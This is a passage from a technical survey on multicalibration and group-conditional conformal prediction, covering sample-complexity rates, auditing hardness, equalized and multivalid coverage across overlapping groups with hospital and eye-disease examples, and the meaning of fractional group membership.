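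### How much data multicalibration needs

Reaching an online error of ε per case takes about ε⁻³ cases. The exponent is the same for learning from a fixed dataset, where *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) showed that about ε⁻³ labelled examples are necessary and sufficient for a multicalibration error of ε, measured by the summed formula. Ordinary calibration needs only about ε⁻² examples, because a developer can estimate the population's average outcome and give everyone that score.

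The proof that about ε⁻³ examples are necessary uses a population with about 1/ε types of people, whose true probabilities rise in steps across the types. A family of groups whose number grows only as a power of log(1/ε) is enough to force a multicalibrated predictor to be close to the true probability of most types. Estimating one type's probability to within ε takes about ε⁻² examples, so estimating most of them takes about ε⁻³. This is a worst-case bound, and a developer with an easier population may need fewer examples.

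Calibrated multiaccuracy is a weaker guarantee that is easier to meet. It requires calibration in the whole population and a correct average score in every group, but not calibration within each group. For example, a score can satisfy it while being too low for women at 0.3 and too high for them at 0.6, if men have the opposite errors. Lu, Noarov and Roth determined its requirements in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (November 2026). The table compares the rates for families of moderate size. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows how fast the requirements grow but should not be used to plan a study.

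| Guarantee and method | Rate | At ε = 0.1 | At ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | ε⁻² | 100 | 400 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, random scores | ε^(−5/2) | 320 | 1,800 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed scores | ε^(−8/3) | 460 | 2,900 |
| Multicalibration, best possible | ε⁻³ | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Multicalibration, earlier game-based methods | ε⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| Multicalibration, 2018 algorithm | ε⁻⁷ | 10 million | 1.3 billion |

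The last row gives the best known guarantee for the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, converted to the summed error. It is an upper limit, and the algorithm may need far less on real data.

Adding groups requires little extra data. The full rate is about log|G|/ε² + 1/ε³ examples, where |G| is the number of groups. At ε = 0.05, the 77,520 groups from the example above add roughly 4,500 examples to the 8,000 from the 1/ε³ term, and doubling the number of groups would add fewer than 300 more. Protecting smaller groups takes much more data. The error weights each group by its share of the population, so a developer must halve ε to give a group half the size the same protection, which increases the 1/ε³ term eightfold.

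If the number of groups stays fixed while ε shrinks, the rate returns to ε⁻². With k groups, a population splits into at most 2^k cells by group membership, and the developer can use each cell's average outcome as its score. This takes about ε⁻² examples times the number of cells. Three groups make at most eight cells, but 20 groups can make over a million, so the ε⁻² rate may not reduce the number of examples needed at any realistic tolerance. The number of cells depends on how the groups overlap. The 90 overlapping groups by sex, age and race, for example, produce only 40 cells. Ignoring constants, separate averages for those cells need 16,000 examples at ε = 0.05, twice as many as the general method, but at ε = 0.01 they need 400,000, compared with a million for the general method.

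### Giving identical people the same score

The first methods to reach the ε⁻³ rate produce random scores, so two people with identical records can receive different scores by chance. This is a drawback for a guarantee meant to make predictions trustworthy. Before 2026, the best methods with fixed scores needed about ε⁻⁶ examples.

Tossing all the coins in advance and keeping the results works if no exact combination of characteristics is common, because the effects of many separate tosses average out. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives a simple case where it fails. Half of the population never has the outcome and the other half always does. In the first half, a predictor gives each person a score of 1/3 with probability 2/3, and otherwise a score of 2/3. In the second half, it reverses these probabilities. Two thirds of the people who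 score 1/3 come from the first half, so the outcome rate at that score is 1/3. The score of 2/3 is calibrated for the same reason. But if everyone in a half has the same characteristics, they must share one toss, and the calibration error is at least 1/6.

Noarov and Roth solve this by restricting the scores that each combination of characteristics can receive. They use the sample to compute an interval for the combination's outcome rate and allow only scores in or near it. The interval is narrow for common combinations, while rare ones get the interval from 0 to 1, which allows every score. In the example, each interval would lie close to 0 or close to 1, so the scores of 1/3 and 2/3 would no longer be available. The more common a combination is, the less the tosses can change its score, so the developer can fix the tosses safely. The resulting predictor gives each person one definite score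 and still needs only about ε⁻³ examples.

Multicalibration therefore needs no more data for fixed scores than for random ones, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Calibrated multiaccuracy does need more data for fixed scores, as the table shows, and Lu and colleagues prove that this difference is unavoidable. Their method for fixed scores may also take exponential time, while their method for random scores is efficient.

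### When the groups are too many to list

Noarov and Roth's method goes through the family group by group, which is impossible for 18 quadrillion groups. Okoroafor studies learners that can access the groups only through an optimisation oracle, a subroutine that takes a list of people with positive and negative weights and returns the group that best separates the positive weights from the negative ones. Training a classifier on weighted examples is the same task, so existing software can often serve as the oracle, at least approximately.

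His algorithm needs about d/ε³ examples, where d is the VC dimension of the family of groups, the largest number of people whom the groups can divide in every possible way. For groups defined by a single upper age limit, d is 1. Earlier algorithms of this type needed 1/ε⁷ examples or more. A learner that can go through the whole family, or a good finite approximation to it, needs only about 1/ε³ + d/ε². Okoroafor proves that relying on the oracle makes the extra examples necessary, at least when d is larger than about 1/ε and the learner makes a reasonable number of calls. With ε = 0.05 and d = 400, the formulas give 3.2 million examples with the oracle and 168,000 without it.

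The proof hides the informative groups among a huge number of random ones, so that the oracle can always return an uninformative one. It therefore doesn't apply to any family that a developer could write down explicitly. A more practical obstacle is the number of calls, which grows as d/ε⁶, or about 26 billion in the same example, and each call means training a classifier. Okoroafor's algorithm shows what is possible in principle, but for now a developer with a very large family will probably use boosting and accept its weaker guarantees.

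### Checking a predictor that someone else has trained

A regulator or a hospital may want to measure the multicalibration error of a finished predictor. This is easy with a short list of groups, because the auditor can add up each group's absolute errors over the score values and report the largest total. Okoroafor shows that when there are too many groups to list, measuring the error can be computationally harder than learning a good predictor from scratch.

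The absolute values make the audit difficult. The oracle can find the group with the largest weighted sum, but to set the weights, the auditor must already know at which scores the group's outcomes are too high and at which they are too low. The error at each score value can have either sign, so 20 values give about a million sign patterns, each of which needs its own oracle call. Okoroafor proves that no efficient method can avoid this in general, unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false. The proof translates a classic hard problem, maximum cut, into an audit. In maximum cut, the nodes of a network must be divided into two sides so that as many links as possible run between them. Each node becomes a score value, and its side becomes the sign of the error there. Even estimating the true error to within a small constant factor is hard, because an efficient way to do so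 would approximate the maximum cut more closely than the assumption allows. The result holds even for families of groups in which the oracle is very fast.

A learner avoids this problem because, unlike an auditor, it can choose the scores. It can test them against a small set of sign patterns, fewer than four for each score value, and meet a standard on those patterns strict enough to rule out large errors on the others. Subgroup fairness does not have this problem because each group has only one gap and therefore only one sign.

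The result concerns worst cases, and many real predictors may be easy to check. An auditor who finds a badly miscalibrated group can still prove it by computing a few averages. But no efficient auditor can certify, for every predictor, that no such group exists by measuring the ordinary error. There are several ways around this limit.

| What the auditor does | Oracle calls with 20 score values | Drawback |
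|---|---|---|
| Try every sign pattern | About 1 million | Calls double with each further score value |
| Test a small fixed set of sign patterns | Fewer than 80 | The estimate may be too low by a factor of about 4.5 |
| Measure the swap error | 40 | Can be up to 20 times the ordinary error |

The swap error is the natural place to start because it is easy to compute, since the auditor can look for the worst group separately at each score. It is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a low value guarantees that the ordinary error is also low. A high value is harder to interpret because the ordinary error may still be small. The auditor could then ask for coarser scores and compute the ordinary error directly by trying every sign pattern, which takes only 1,024 calls with ten score values. Estimating the swap error takes more data, about md/ε² examples for m score values, compared with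 (d + m)/ε² for the ordinary error.

### Errors that no sample can reveal

Okoroafor's auditor may have plenty of data but too little computing time. For some other error measures, no finite amount of data is enough. In *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026) consider how far a predictor's scores would have to move, on average, to become perfectly multicalibrated. This distance seems a natural measure because it describes how much repair a predictor needs.

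Their counterexample has three equally common types of people, with true probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, and two groups, one containing types 1 and 2 and the other types 2 and 3. Everyone has a score of 0.5. Both groups have an average outcome of 0.5, so the predictor is perfectly multicalibrated and its distance from multicalibration is 0. If type 3's probability rises by a millionth, the second group's average is slightly above 0.5. A constant score would then have to be slightly above 0.5 in the second group and exactly 0.5 in the first, which is impossible because type 2 belongs to both. The only perfectly multicalibrated predictor now gives each type its true probability, and the original predictor is about 0.3 away from it. To detect this, an auditor would have to distinguish 0.8 from 0.800001, and since the change can be arbitrarily small, no fixed sample size is enough.

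The summed error that Okoroafor studies does not have this problem. In the example it rises from zero to only a third of a millionth, so an auditor can estimate it from a finite sample. But the example also shows that a predictor with a tiny multicalibration error can be far from any perfectly multicalibrated one. Measuring each group's distance from calibration separately and taking the largest has the same limitation. The result changes smoothly and can be estimated, but it can be close to zero for a predictor that needs large changes to become multicalibrated.

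Derhake and colleagues fix the distance measure by also requiring calibration on all intersections of the groups. In the example, type 2 is the intersection of the two groups, so its score must be 0.2, and the distance is about 0.3 with or without the extra millionth. The measure now changes smoothly, but k groups can divide the population into up to 2^k cells, and the auditor has to learn about each of them. Suppose everyone has a score of 0.5, and the auditor wants to know whether everyone has an even chance or whether the outcome is certain in half of the cells and impossible in the rest. Until the sample contains two people from the same cell, the outcomes look like coin tosses in both cases. Finding two such people can take a sample of roughly a million with 40 groups and a billion with 60.

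Families with few cells are more manageable, and Derhake and colleagues give an estimator for them. Their bound on the amount of data it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of cells, which is a factor of 2.56 million for the 40 cells of sex, age and race. They describe the bound as loose.

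## Theory: equal coverage across overlapping groups

Overlapping groups cause the same problem for prediction sets as for risk scores, because changing the threshold for one group also changes coverage in every group that shares members with it. The target is simpler for prediction sets, because every group should reach the same coverage, such as 90 percent, whereas the right average score differs from group to group.

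### Equalized coverage and separate thresholds

*With Malice Towards None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard of equalized coverage. In one of its examples, a college admissions office receives a range for each applicant's future grade average. The ranges must have the same coverage in every protected group, but they may differ in width. If a predictor was trained mostly on one group and fits another badly, the second group gets wider ranges, so the office can see that the predictor provides little information about those applicants. Romano and colleagues think that unequal widths should prompt developers to collect more data. They offer the standard as a way to inform decision makers, who still choose whom to admit.

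When groups do not overlap, a separate threshold for each group achieves this. A developer can still train the predictor on everyone, so that a small group benefits from the data on larger ones, and use each group's own calibration data only to set its threshold. If a group has m calibration examples and no misfit scores tie, its coverage lies between 90 percent and 90 percent plus 1/(m + 1). Coverage is therefore only roughly equal across groups. A group with 18 examples gets 18/19, or 94.7 percent, while a group with 1,000 gets almost exactly 90 percent.

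This method is a case of Mondrian conformal prediction, named after the painter Piet Mondrian (*Conformal Prediction*, 2020). Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, motivates it with a predictor whose error rate is 5 percent overall but 10 percent for men and zero for women. He notes that both men and women could object to the 5 percent figure. His categories can also depend on the outcome. For example, a spam filter can have one threshold for spam and another for legitimate mail, because blocking a legitimate message does more harm than letting spam through.

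Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression*, object that equalized coverage can hide differences between people with the same outcome. In a standard income dataset, they equalized coverage between men and women and found that the intervals still missed low-income women more often than low-income men. They propose equal coverage between groups at each outcome level instead, which generally conflicts with equalized coverage. Suppose intervals cover 95 percent of low earners and 80 percent of high earners in both groups. Coverage is then 90 percent in a group with two thirds low earners and 85 percent in a group with one third. Both standards can sometimes be met when there are more than two outcome levels, although Wang and colleagues state the conflict as a strict impossibility. For example, if coverage is 95 percent at low and high incomes and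 80 percent at middle incomes, two groups with the same share of middle earners meet both standards, even if their shares of low and high earners differ.

### Why no method can promise coverage to each individual

The first section mentioned a theorem that a coverage guarantee for every exact combination of characteristics leads to infinitely long intervals. Suppose a hospital predicts patients' lengths of stay from measurements so precise that no two patients match. Patients whose measurements fall within a tiny range around the next patient's might have extremely scattered lengths of stay, while everyone else's are ordinary. If the range is narrow enough, the calibration data almost certainly include nobody in it, so they look the same whether or not the scatter exists. A method that guarantees her 90 percent coverage in both cases must therefore give her an enormous interval in both. Because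 the scatter could be arbitrarily wide, no finite interval is long enough.

Vovk proves that such a method must return an infinitely long set with a probability of at least 90 percent. When the outcome is a category, the set must include each possible category with at least that probability, so if there are 100 possible diagnoses, the set would contain at least 90 of them on average. The result does not apply when many patients share exactly the same recorded characteristics, because the hospital can then calibrate on those patients alone. Statisticians can also get close to individual coverage in large samples by assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

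Weakening the coverage requirement does not help much if the family still includes every group above a certain size. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) considers 95 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude solution is to aim for 99.5 percent coverage overall. Even if all the errors fell on a single tenth of the population, that group's error rate would be 5 percent. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can produce intervals much shorter on average than these without assumptions about the data distribution, because the family includes arbitrary collections of people who have nothing in common. They therefore restrict the family, for instance to groups of patients who resemble one another, and show that the increase in interval length depends on the family's VC dimension.

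### The widest-set rule

Setting a separate threshold for each group does not work even for a short list of overlapping groups. Suppose a hospital wants to predict length of stay for 1,000 patients, and the groups are everyone, women and people over 65. Suppose also that in each of the four cells below, the predictor's errors are spread evenly between zero and the largest error shown.

| | People | Largest error | Coverage, one threshold for all | Coverage, widest set |
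|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 400 | 4 days | 100% | 100% |
| Younger women | 400 | 6 days | 95% | 100% |
| Older men | 100 | 8 days | 71% | 100% |
| Older women | 100 | 12 days | 48% | 80% |
| All women | 500 | | 86% | 96% |
| All older people | 200 | | 60% | 90% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | | 90% | 98% |

A single threshold of 5.71 days gives 90 percent coverage overall but only 60 percent for older people. Calibrating each group separately gives a threshold of 6 days for women and 9.6 days for older people, but older women belong to both groups. Using the 6-day threshold for them lowers coverage among older people to 75 percent, while using the 9.6-day threshold raises coverage among women to 96 percent.

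The hospital could calibrate each cell separately, but m overlapping groups can create 2^m cells, many of them nearly empty. Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, simulated this approach with 100 calibration examples and outcomes made up of three yes-or-no labels, which gave eight cells. The resulting sets contained 6.3 of the eight possible outcomes on average. In a rare group, they missed the true outcome only 0.5 percent of the time, although the target allowed 10 percent.

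Barber and colleagues compute a set for each group a person belongs to and use the widest. Widening a set can never remove the true outcome, so every group in the family keeps at least its target coverage. As the last column of the table shows, overall coverage is then 98 percent, and most people's intervals are wider than necessary. Older women still have only 80 percent coverage, because they are not a group in the family. More data will not remove the excess coverage, which comes from the difference between the groups' true thresholds. In *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022) used the same rule to predict incomes from US census data, and it likewise gave some groups far more than the target coverage.

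### A threshold made of group terms

Jung and colleagues avoid the choice between thresholds by building each person's threshold as a sum. There is one term for each group in the family, and a person's threshold is

t(i) = Σ_g λ_g w_g(i),

where w_g(i) is person i's group weight for g, here 0 or 1. In the hospital example, every patient gets the term for everyone, women get a second term, and older women get all three.

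To find the terms, a developer uses quantile regression, which minimises the pinball loss. For a misfit score s, a threshold t and a target of 90 percent, this loss is

0.9 (s − t) if s > t, and 0.1 (t − s) otherwise.

A threshold that is too low by one day therefore adds nine times as much loss as one that is too high by one day. A small increase in the threshold lowers the loss by 0.9 per day for each person whose outcome it misses and raises the loss by 0.1 per day for each person whose outcome it covers. With one threshold for everyone, these effects balance when the threshold covers nine people for each one it misses, which is 90 percent coverage.

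The same argument works for each group term. Changing λ_g moves the thresholds of that group's members and nobody else's. Let c(i) be 1 if person i's set contains the true outcome and 0 if it does not. The derivative of the total loss with respect to λ_g is

Σ w_g(i) (c(i) − 0.9).

At the minimum, this derivative is zero for every group, so the average of c(i) among the group's members is 0.9. The minimisation sets all the derivatives to zero together, and the groups may overlap in any way. (The argument assumes that no misfit score exactly equals its threshold.)

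For the hospital, the minimum is at 3.52 days for everyone, plus 2 for women and 4.32 for people over 65.

| | Threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 3.52 days | 88% |
| Younger women | 3.52 + 2 = 5.52 days | 92% |
| Older men | 3.52 + 4.32 = 7.84 days | 98% |
| Older women | 3.52 + 2 + 4.32 = 9.84 days | 82% |
| All women | | 90% |
| All older people | | 90% |
| Everyone | | 90% |

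The thresholds cover 450 of the 500 women and miss 50. Raising the term for women would increase the loss at a rate of 450 × 0.1 = 45 and reduce it at a rate of 50 × 0.9 = 45, so moving it would not lower the loss. The average threshold is 5.4 days, compared with 6.6 under the widest-set rule. Men and younger people also have 90 percent coverage, because they are the people left when women or older people are subtracted from everyone.

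Jung and colleagues call the condition on the derivative quantile multiaccuracy because it has the same form as multiaccuracy, with coverage in place of the outcome and the target in place of the score. It also has the same weakness, since errors within a group can cancel. In the hospital example, older women have 82 percent coverage and older men 98. The hospital could add a term for older women, but then every cell would effectively have its own threshold again. The method reduces the data needed only when the family leaves out most of the finest combinations. With 20 overlapping groups and one term shared by everyone, the developer estimates 21 numbers instead of up to a million thresholds.

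### Fitting once or refitting for each person

Jung and colleagues fit the terms once on the calibration data and apply them to everyone. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, show that the resulting sets can cover too little when there are many terms for the amount of data, because the terms fit the calibration cases better than they fit new people. The effect exists even with a single term. With ten calibration cases, quantile regression may put the threshold at the ninth smallest misfit score, which covers a new case with probability only 9/11, or 82 percent.

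Gibbs and colleagues correct for this by including the new person in the fit. Her outcome is unknown, so they try each possibility. To test a stay of seven days, they add her to the calibration data with that outcome, refit all the terms, and keep seven in her prediction set if its misfit is no larger than her fitted threshold. When the outcome tried is her true one, the fit covers at least 90 percent of each group's members in the enlarged dataset. She is equally likely to be any of those members, so her own chance of coverage is also at least 90 percent. If everyone is the only group in the family, this procedure reduces to split conformal prediction. Gibbs and colleagues also give an algorithm that avoids refitting for every possible outcome.

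Their coverage can exceed the target, because the fitted thresholds pass exactly through some of the misfit scores, roughly one for each term, and those cases count as covered. If the misfit scores vary continuously, coverage in group g is at most

0.9 + |G| / ((n + 1) P(g)),

where |G| is the number of groups, n the number of calibration examples and P(g) the group's share of the population. With 12 groups and 10,000 examples, a group that makes up 5 percent of the population has between 90 and 92.4 percent coverage. With 1,000 examples, the upper limit is above 100 percent and therefore says nothing. A randomised version of the method achieves exactly 90 percent.

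For the particular calibration data that a hospital has drawn, the batch method of Jung and colleagues guarantees with high probability that coverage in every group will be close to 90 percent across all future patients. But it requires misfit scores that are not too concentrated at any value, and its margin of error shrinks only with the fourth root of n, so halving the margin takes 16 times as much data. The method of Gibbs and colleagues guarantees at least 90 percent coverage without this assumption, and its excess over 90 percent halves when the data double, but the guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples that the hospital might have drawn. In their simulations, coverage also stayed close to the target from one sample to the next, while the batch method fell noticeably short with one term for every 10 or 20 examples. Their method seems better when data are scarce. With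 a few terms and tens of thousands of examples, the simpler batch method should do about as well.

Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu (2023), in *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning*, also drop the assumption about concentrated scores but keep a guarantee for the particular sample. They build a separate set predictor for each group, then use further data to learn a combined predictor that misses only slightly more often in any group than the best of the separate predictors. This excess shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. However, the learning step counts only misses, so the guarantee does not prevent the combined sets from being too wide.

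### Multivalid coverage

Group-conditional coverage permits the useless rule from the first section, which returns every possible outcome with probability 0.9 and an empty set otherwise. This rule has 90 percent coverage in every group, however the groups are defined. In *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022), Bastani, Gupta and colleagues call this cheating and rule it out with multivalid coverage, which requires the target coverage within each group at each value of the threshold. The useless rule fails because its coverage is 100 percent at the threshold that returns every outcome and zero at the threshold that returns none.

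Multivalid coverage strengthens group-conditional coverage in the same way that multicalibration strengthens multiaccuracy. The stronger guarantee matters to anyone who acts on a particular interval. In the hospital example, a doctor may see an interval of "plus or minus 9.84 days". Intervals of that width contain the true value 82 percent of the time, even though coverage is 90 percent for women, for older people and overall.

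Jung and colleagues' algorithm for multivalid coverage, BatchMVP, corrects thresholds much as the multicalibration algorithm corrects scores.

1. Round all thresholds to a grid of allowed values.
2. For each group and each threshold value, find the members who have that threshold and measure their coverage. Multiply the squared gap from 90 percent by these people's share of the population.
3. Take the combination with the largest result and shift its threshold to the grid value that brings coverage closest to 90 percent.
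4. Repeat until the error, added up over thresholds, is within the tolerance for every group.

Starting from the thresholds in the last table, the algorithm would raise the threshold for women at 9.84 days to about 10.8, because their coverage is only 82 percent. These are exactly the older women, although the family contains no such group. Three more corrections would bring the other cells to 90 percent. This works because each cell happens to have its own threshold. If older and younger women shared a threshold, the two groups' errors could still cancel.

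The algorithm stops because each correction lowers the average pinball loss, which replaces the squared error used in the earlier proof. The argument again assumes that misfit scores are not too concentrated. If many people had the same score, a tiny change in the threshold could move coverage from far too low to far too high, and no threshold would give the right coverage.

As with multicalibration, the guarantee is weaker for small groups. For a tolerance α, the coverage error of people who share a group and a threshold is at most √(α/s), where s is their share of the population. At α = 0.0001, the error is at most 2 percentage points if they make up a quarter of the population and 10 points if they make up 1 percent. The proof by Jung and colleagues requires an unrealistically large sample, with a leading constant of more than 90,000, but on census data from California the algorithm finished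 after about 11 corrections.

### When outcomes arrive one at a time

Bastani and colleagues' algorithm works online. It needs no calibration data and doesn't assume that future cases resemble past ones. For every combination of group and threshold value, it keeps a tally of how far past coverage has been above or below the target. For each new person, it combines the tallies for all of that person's groups and chooses at random between two neighbouring thresholds. It then observes the true outcome and updates the tallies. The random choice keeps the tallies balanced, much as the forecaster in online multicalibration balances its errors across groups.

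After n cases with a given group and threshold, the coverage error is on the order of 1/√n. Chance alone would cause errors of that order, although the bound also grows with the number of groups and thresholds. The algorithm needs the true outcomes promptly, so it suits daily stock returns better than mortgages. Bastani and colleagues tested it on 20 years of stock data, sorted by misfit score to make prediction difficult. An earlier online method reached its overall coverage target by returning the whole range of outcomes on most days. The multivalid algorithm kept adjusting its thresholds to the misfit scores and returned informative intervals.

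A simpler algorithm updates the group terms directly. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, take a small step against the derivative of the pinball loss after each case. If η is the step size, a miss raises the terms of all the person's groups by 0.9η, and a hit lowers them by 0.1η. Starting from zero, a group's term after T of its members is therefore

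λ_g = η (0.9 × misses − 0.1 × hits) = η T (0.9 − coverage).

The coverage error is λ_g/(ηT), so coverage approaches 90 percent as long as λ_g grows more slowly than T. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that λ_g grows at most like the square root of the total number of cases, and in their experiments it grew much more slowly. Their method converged faster than Bastani and colleagues' method but guarantees only group-conditional coverage.

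Multivalid coverage has been proved equivalent to a standard from game theory called no swap regret. An algorithm has no swap regret if it could not have appreciably reduced its total loss by taking any threshold value it used and replacing it throughout with another single value. When this holds for the pinball loss within every group, the thresholds have multivalid coverage, and the converse is also true, provided that misfit scores are not too concentrated. Developers can therefore use existing swap-regret algorithms to achieve multivalid coverage. The weaker and more common standard, which compares the algorithm only with the best fixed threshold, does not guarantee coverage against adversarial data.

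### Controlling losses other than misses

Coverage counts every miss equally. But if a patient's eye disease is grade 4 on a scale from 0 to 4, a prediction set containing only grade 3 is a smaller mistake than one containing only grade 0. Conformal risk control instead limits the average of a chosen loss, such as the distance from the true grade to the nearest grade in the set. The loss must never increase when the set grows. Aldirawi and Guo extend the method to overlapping groups, including groups defined by the outcome itself, and compare two ways to meet every group's limit.

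One method calibrates a set for each group separately and returns the union. The other, direct calibration, measures the loss of the complete set the patient will receive, finds the threshold each group needs, and applies the largest threshold to everyone. Separate calibration can be too cautious because it ignores grades outside the group. Suppose the possible grades are 0, 1 and 2, and one group consists of patients with grade 0 or 2. If a patient has grade 0 and the set contains 1 and 2, the true distance is 1, but the group's calculation leaves out grade 1 and gives a distance of 2. In a model of this kind with squared distances, Aldirawi and Guo prove that the union must contain at least 2.750 grades on average, while direct calibration can meet the same limits with 2.675.

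The order reversed on 2,428 images of eyes from people with diabetes, where the union contained 2.322 grades on average and direct calibration 2.518. Patients with severe disease needed a very high threshold, and direct calibration applied it to everyone, including healthy patients, whose average loss fell to 0.002 against a limit of 0.1. Neither method is better in general, but a shared threshold makes sets larger than necessary when groups need very different thresholds. Aldirawi and Guo could not verify that the classifier had been trained on other images, so the result may not carry over to new patients.

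Demographic groups do not depend on the outcome, so every possible grade counts in each of a patient's groups and the union is the same as the widest-set rule. For ordinary coverage, Aldirawi and Guo combine that rule with group terms. They fit the terms on one part of the data, subtract them from the misfit scores, and apply the widest-set rule to the remainder on another part. Every group is guaranteed to reach its target even if the fit is poor. If the fit is good, the groups' remaining thresholds are nearly equal, so the excess coverage disappears as the data grow. Kandinsky conformal prediction, a related method, also fits group terms but does not apply the widest-set rule afterward. When there is little data, splitting it can make the prediction sets larger. In the simulation with eight possible outcomes and 100 examples, the combined method returned about 6.0 outcomes on average, compared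 with 4.6 for the plain union.

### The support barrier for small groups

With fewer than nine calibration examples, split conformal prediction at 90 percent returns every possible outcome. Aldirawi and Guo show that other rules with the same guarantee face this limit too. Suppose a group has eight examples, all with a misfit of zero, and a rule responds with a finite threshold. Add a ninth person whose misfit is above that threshold, and choose one of the nine at random as the new case. The probability of choosing the exception is 1/9, or about 11 percent. The other eight are then the same eight zeros, so the rule returns the same threshold and misses the new case. This exceeds the permitted 10 percent, so the rule must return every outcome. With nine examples, the probability would be 1/10, which is just allowed.

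This support barrier applies whenever n + 1 < B/α, where n is the group's number of calibration examples, B is the largest possible loss and α is the permitted average loss. For ordinary coverage, B is 1, so a 95 percent target needs at least 19 examples. In the eye study, B was 4 and α was 0.1, so a group needed at least 39. Grade 3 averaged about 23.5 calibration images, and calibrating each grade separately gave it the trivial threshold in every repetition.

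The result applies only to rules that involve no randomness, use only the group's own calibration examples, and guarantee the target for every exchangeable distribution of losses. By the argument above, such a rule must return the trivial set when all the examples have zero loss, but not necessarily for other data. Aldirawi and Guo prove that the set is trivial for any data only if the rule also ignores the order of the examples and can choose any threshold in a continuous interval. A rule that uses data from other groups or relies on assumptions about the distribution may do better.

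Borrowing through group terms is not always enough for a small group, however. Suppose a new patient belongs to a group with eight calibration examples, and the method of Gibbs and colleagues checks whether an extremely long stay belongs in her prediction set. Each unit increase in the group's term reduces the loss on her stay by 0.9 until the stay is covered, and increases the loss on the eight examples by at most 8 × 0.1 = 0.8. The fit therefore always raises the term enough to cover the stay, so her set contains every possible stay. The batch method would give her a finite interval, but its guarantee is very weak for such a small group.

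How much a group below the barrier enlarges everyone's prediction sets depends on the method. When Aldirawi and Guo used three quarters of the eye data to fit group terms and other adjustments, the severe group fell below the barrier in 98 percent of repetitions. Direct calibration gave nearly everyone all five grades, with an average set size of 4.99. The union's sets averaged 3.77 grades, because the severe group's trivial threshold put only grades 3 and 4 into every patient's set, and the other groups' thresholds still determined whether the milder grades were included.

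## Theory: what the guarantees mean for partial members

The examples so far placed each person either inside or outside a group, but real membership is often less definite. A hospital may not know a patient's ethnic group, a patient may have parents from two groups, and a category such as "disabled" has no sharp boundary. An analyst might assign a group weight of 0.5 in all three cases. The formulas for calibration and coverage work with 0.5 just as they do with 0 and 1, but the resulting guarantee means something different in each case.

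### Three meanings of a weight of 0.5

A membership weight can be a probability. If a patient's record leaves out her ethnic group, for example, the hospital might estimate a 50 percent chance that she belongs to a particular one. She either belongs to that group or doesn't, but the hospital doesn't know which, and asking her would change the weight to 0 or 1.

A weight can also be a share rather than a probability. Heller, Williamson and Ghahramani (2008), in *Statistical Models for Partial Membership*, give the example of someone who is partly Asian and partly European. They point out that a DNA test could resolve uncertainty about a person's background but could not give a person of mixed background only one. The encyclopedia entry *Mixed Membership Models* likewise contrasts "1/4 European and 3/4 Asian ancestry" with a 25 percent chance of being European.

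Finally, a weight can measure how closely a person fits a category. *Describing disability through individual-level mixture models for multivariate binary data* (2007) studies people aged 65 and over. It estimates that 15 percent are healthy and have no disabilities, and it describes everyone else by membership scores for eight extreme profiles of disability. A man who needs help only with bathing is disabled to some degree, and more information about him would not settle whether he belongs to the category.

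Readers cannot tell from the number alone which meaning applies. According to *Partial membership models for soft clustering of multivariate football player performance data* (2024), a 50/50 split in an ordinary clustering model means that the player's cluster is uncertain, while in a partial membership model it means that he is half midfielder and half striker. In *Validation of Soft Classification Models using Partial Class Memberships* (2013), a paper on grading brain tumours, the same number can mean either ambiguity or uncertainty.

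The mathematics can be identical too. *Probabilistic Fair Clustering* (Esmaeili, Brubach and colleagues, 2020) divides people into clusters with a balanced mix of groups. In one version, each person has a single true group, known only as a probability, and in another, each person has a position on an ordered scale such as age or income. When the first version has two groups, the same algorithm solves both, because dividing positions on a scale from 0 to R by R gives weights from 0 to 1, just like the probabilities.

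The difference between uncertain and partial membership matters when predicting an outcome. Suppose a condition affects 10 percent of one group and 50 percent of another. If a patient belongs wholly to one group and is equally likely to belong to either, the right score is 0.30. If a patient is half one and half the other, the shares alone do not determine the risk. The model of Heller and colleagues averages the two groups' log-odds, which gives 0.25. Mixed membership models instead draw each trait from one of the person's groups, with probabilities equal to the shares, which gives 0.30.

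Real risks can be much further from the midpoint. A child has a recessive disorder such as Tay-Sachs only if they inherit a faulty copy of the gene from each parent. Suppose 1 in 30 people in one population and 1 in 300 in another are carriers. A child's risk is 1 in 3,600 if both parents come from the first population, 1 in 360,000 if both come from the second, and 1 in 36,000 if one comes from each. The midpoint between the two populations' risks is about 1 in 7,100, five times the risk for a child with one parent from each.

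### Calibration and coverage with fractional weights

Among the people with score v, a group's weighted calibration error is

Σ w(i) (v − y(i)) / Σ w(i),

which is positive when the score is too high. Its weighted coverage is

Σ w(i) c(i) / Σ w(i),

where c(i) is again 1 for a prediction set that contains the true outcome and 0 otherwise. In both averages, two half members count as much as one full member.

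Gibbs and colleagues show that weighted coverage is ordinary coverage in a different population, where each person's chance of being the next case is proportional to their weight. In a group with 100 full members and 200 half members, the next case would be a full member half of the time. A 90 percent guarantee for the group applies to a person drawn this way and doesn't guarantee 90 percent coverage for the half members alone.

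Several recent theory papers define groups by fractional weights. Gopalan and colleagues allow any weight between 0 and 1 for each person. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* also lets the weight depend on the score, and notes that existing online algorithms handle such weights at the same rates as ordinary groups. The hard cases behind its lower bounds use only weights of 0 and 1, so fractional weights do not make the online problem harder in the worst case. Some results, such as Okoroafor's, cover only binary membership.

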